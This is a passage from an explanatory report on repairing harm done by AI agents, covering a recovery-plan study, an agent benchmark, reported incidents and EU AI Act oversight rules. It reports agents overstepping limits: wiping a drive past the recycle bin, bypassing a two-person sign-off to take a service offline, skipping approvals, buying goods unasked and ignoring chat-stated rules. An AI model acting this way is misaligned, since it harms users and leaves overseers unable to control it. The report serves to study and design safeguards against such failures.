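They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew eight criteria from the explanations: how thorough a plan is, how well it sticks to the core problem, how likely it is to work, how fast it is, whether it prevents a repeat, whether it causes new harm, how well it informs people, and how far it respects the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons using these criteria. People tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. Informing and consulting the user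 mattered more in sensitive settings, such as mental health support.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop that begin after the harm has occurred. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working normally with two versions that drafted ten plans and picked one. The first version picked using the written criteria, and the second used a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. Human judges compared the complete repairs. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the version with the trained model to the ordinary agent 67% of the time, and the version with the written criteria to the ordinary agent 61% of the time.

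These gains are real but modest, and they reflect which repair people preferred, not how much damage remained. The agent in the test is also told that something has gone wrong, and detecting that is often the hardest part in practice. Judges often disagreed about the plans. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, kappa was only 0.15, compared with 0.91 for the incident categories above. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people want different things from a repair, which is a good reason to show the user the plan before carrying it out. A user who has just struggled to stop an agent may not want it to change anything else. Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make it worse.

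No plan helps if the means to repair the damage are gone. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the data failed. In another, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. PocketOS was luckier because its data still existed, although only Railway could recover it. Before an agent deletes or overwrites anything, the software around it should therefore save a copy somewhere the agent can't reach.

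### Whether less autonomy would prevent these failures

Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, and argue that giving agents less autonomy changes the form a failure takes without removing it. Making agents ask for approval more often also has weaknesses. The agent may skip an approval, or none may be required for the action that matters. An agent can also inherit a person's right to approve. Amazon's programming agent Kiro, working with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. People who see too many requests also stop reading them, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers showed.

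The form of a failure matters a great deal. A wrong suggestion that the user can ignore is much better than a wrong deletion. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that could only report would have returned a list.

Their data also can't show that lowering autonomy fails to reduce harm, since nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely at each level. They acknowledge that they found every category at both levels partly because of how they built the categories. They object to treating approvals as sufficient, not to approvals themselves.

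In both incidents, the safeguards existed only as text. Yue had asked in the conversation for an approval before every change, and PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands. Nobody carelessly approved a harmful action in either case. This suggests that more requests of the same kind would have added little, whereas one approval enforced by the email service or the hosting company would probably have prevented the harm. Limiting what the agent can do is even more dependable, because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. For example, a payment card with a €300 limit would protect the traveller better than a tenth confirmation message.

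### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee a system to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Companies that use such systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

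The duty was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

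An agent that books flights is unlikely to count as high-risk, so this article gives the traveller no right to a stop button. An agent that screens job applicants probably would count. A stop that works only if the model follows a chat message would be hard to reconcile with the requirement, since it might not halt the system.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is the difficult part for software that acts in the world. If a recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 100 of 200 rejection letters, someone still has to find out which applicants received one and whether they should have.
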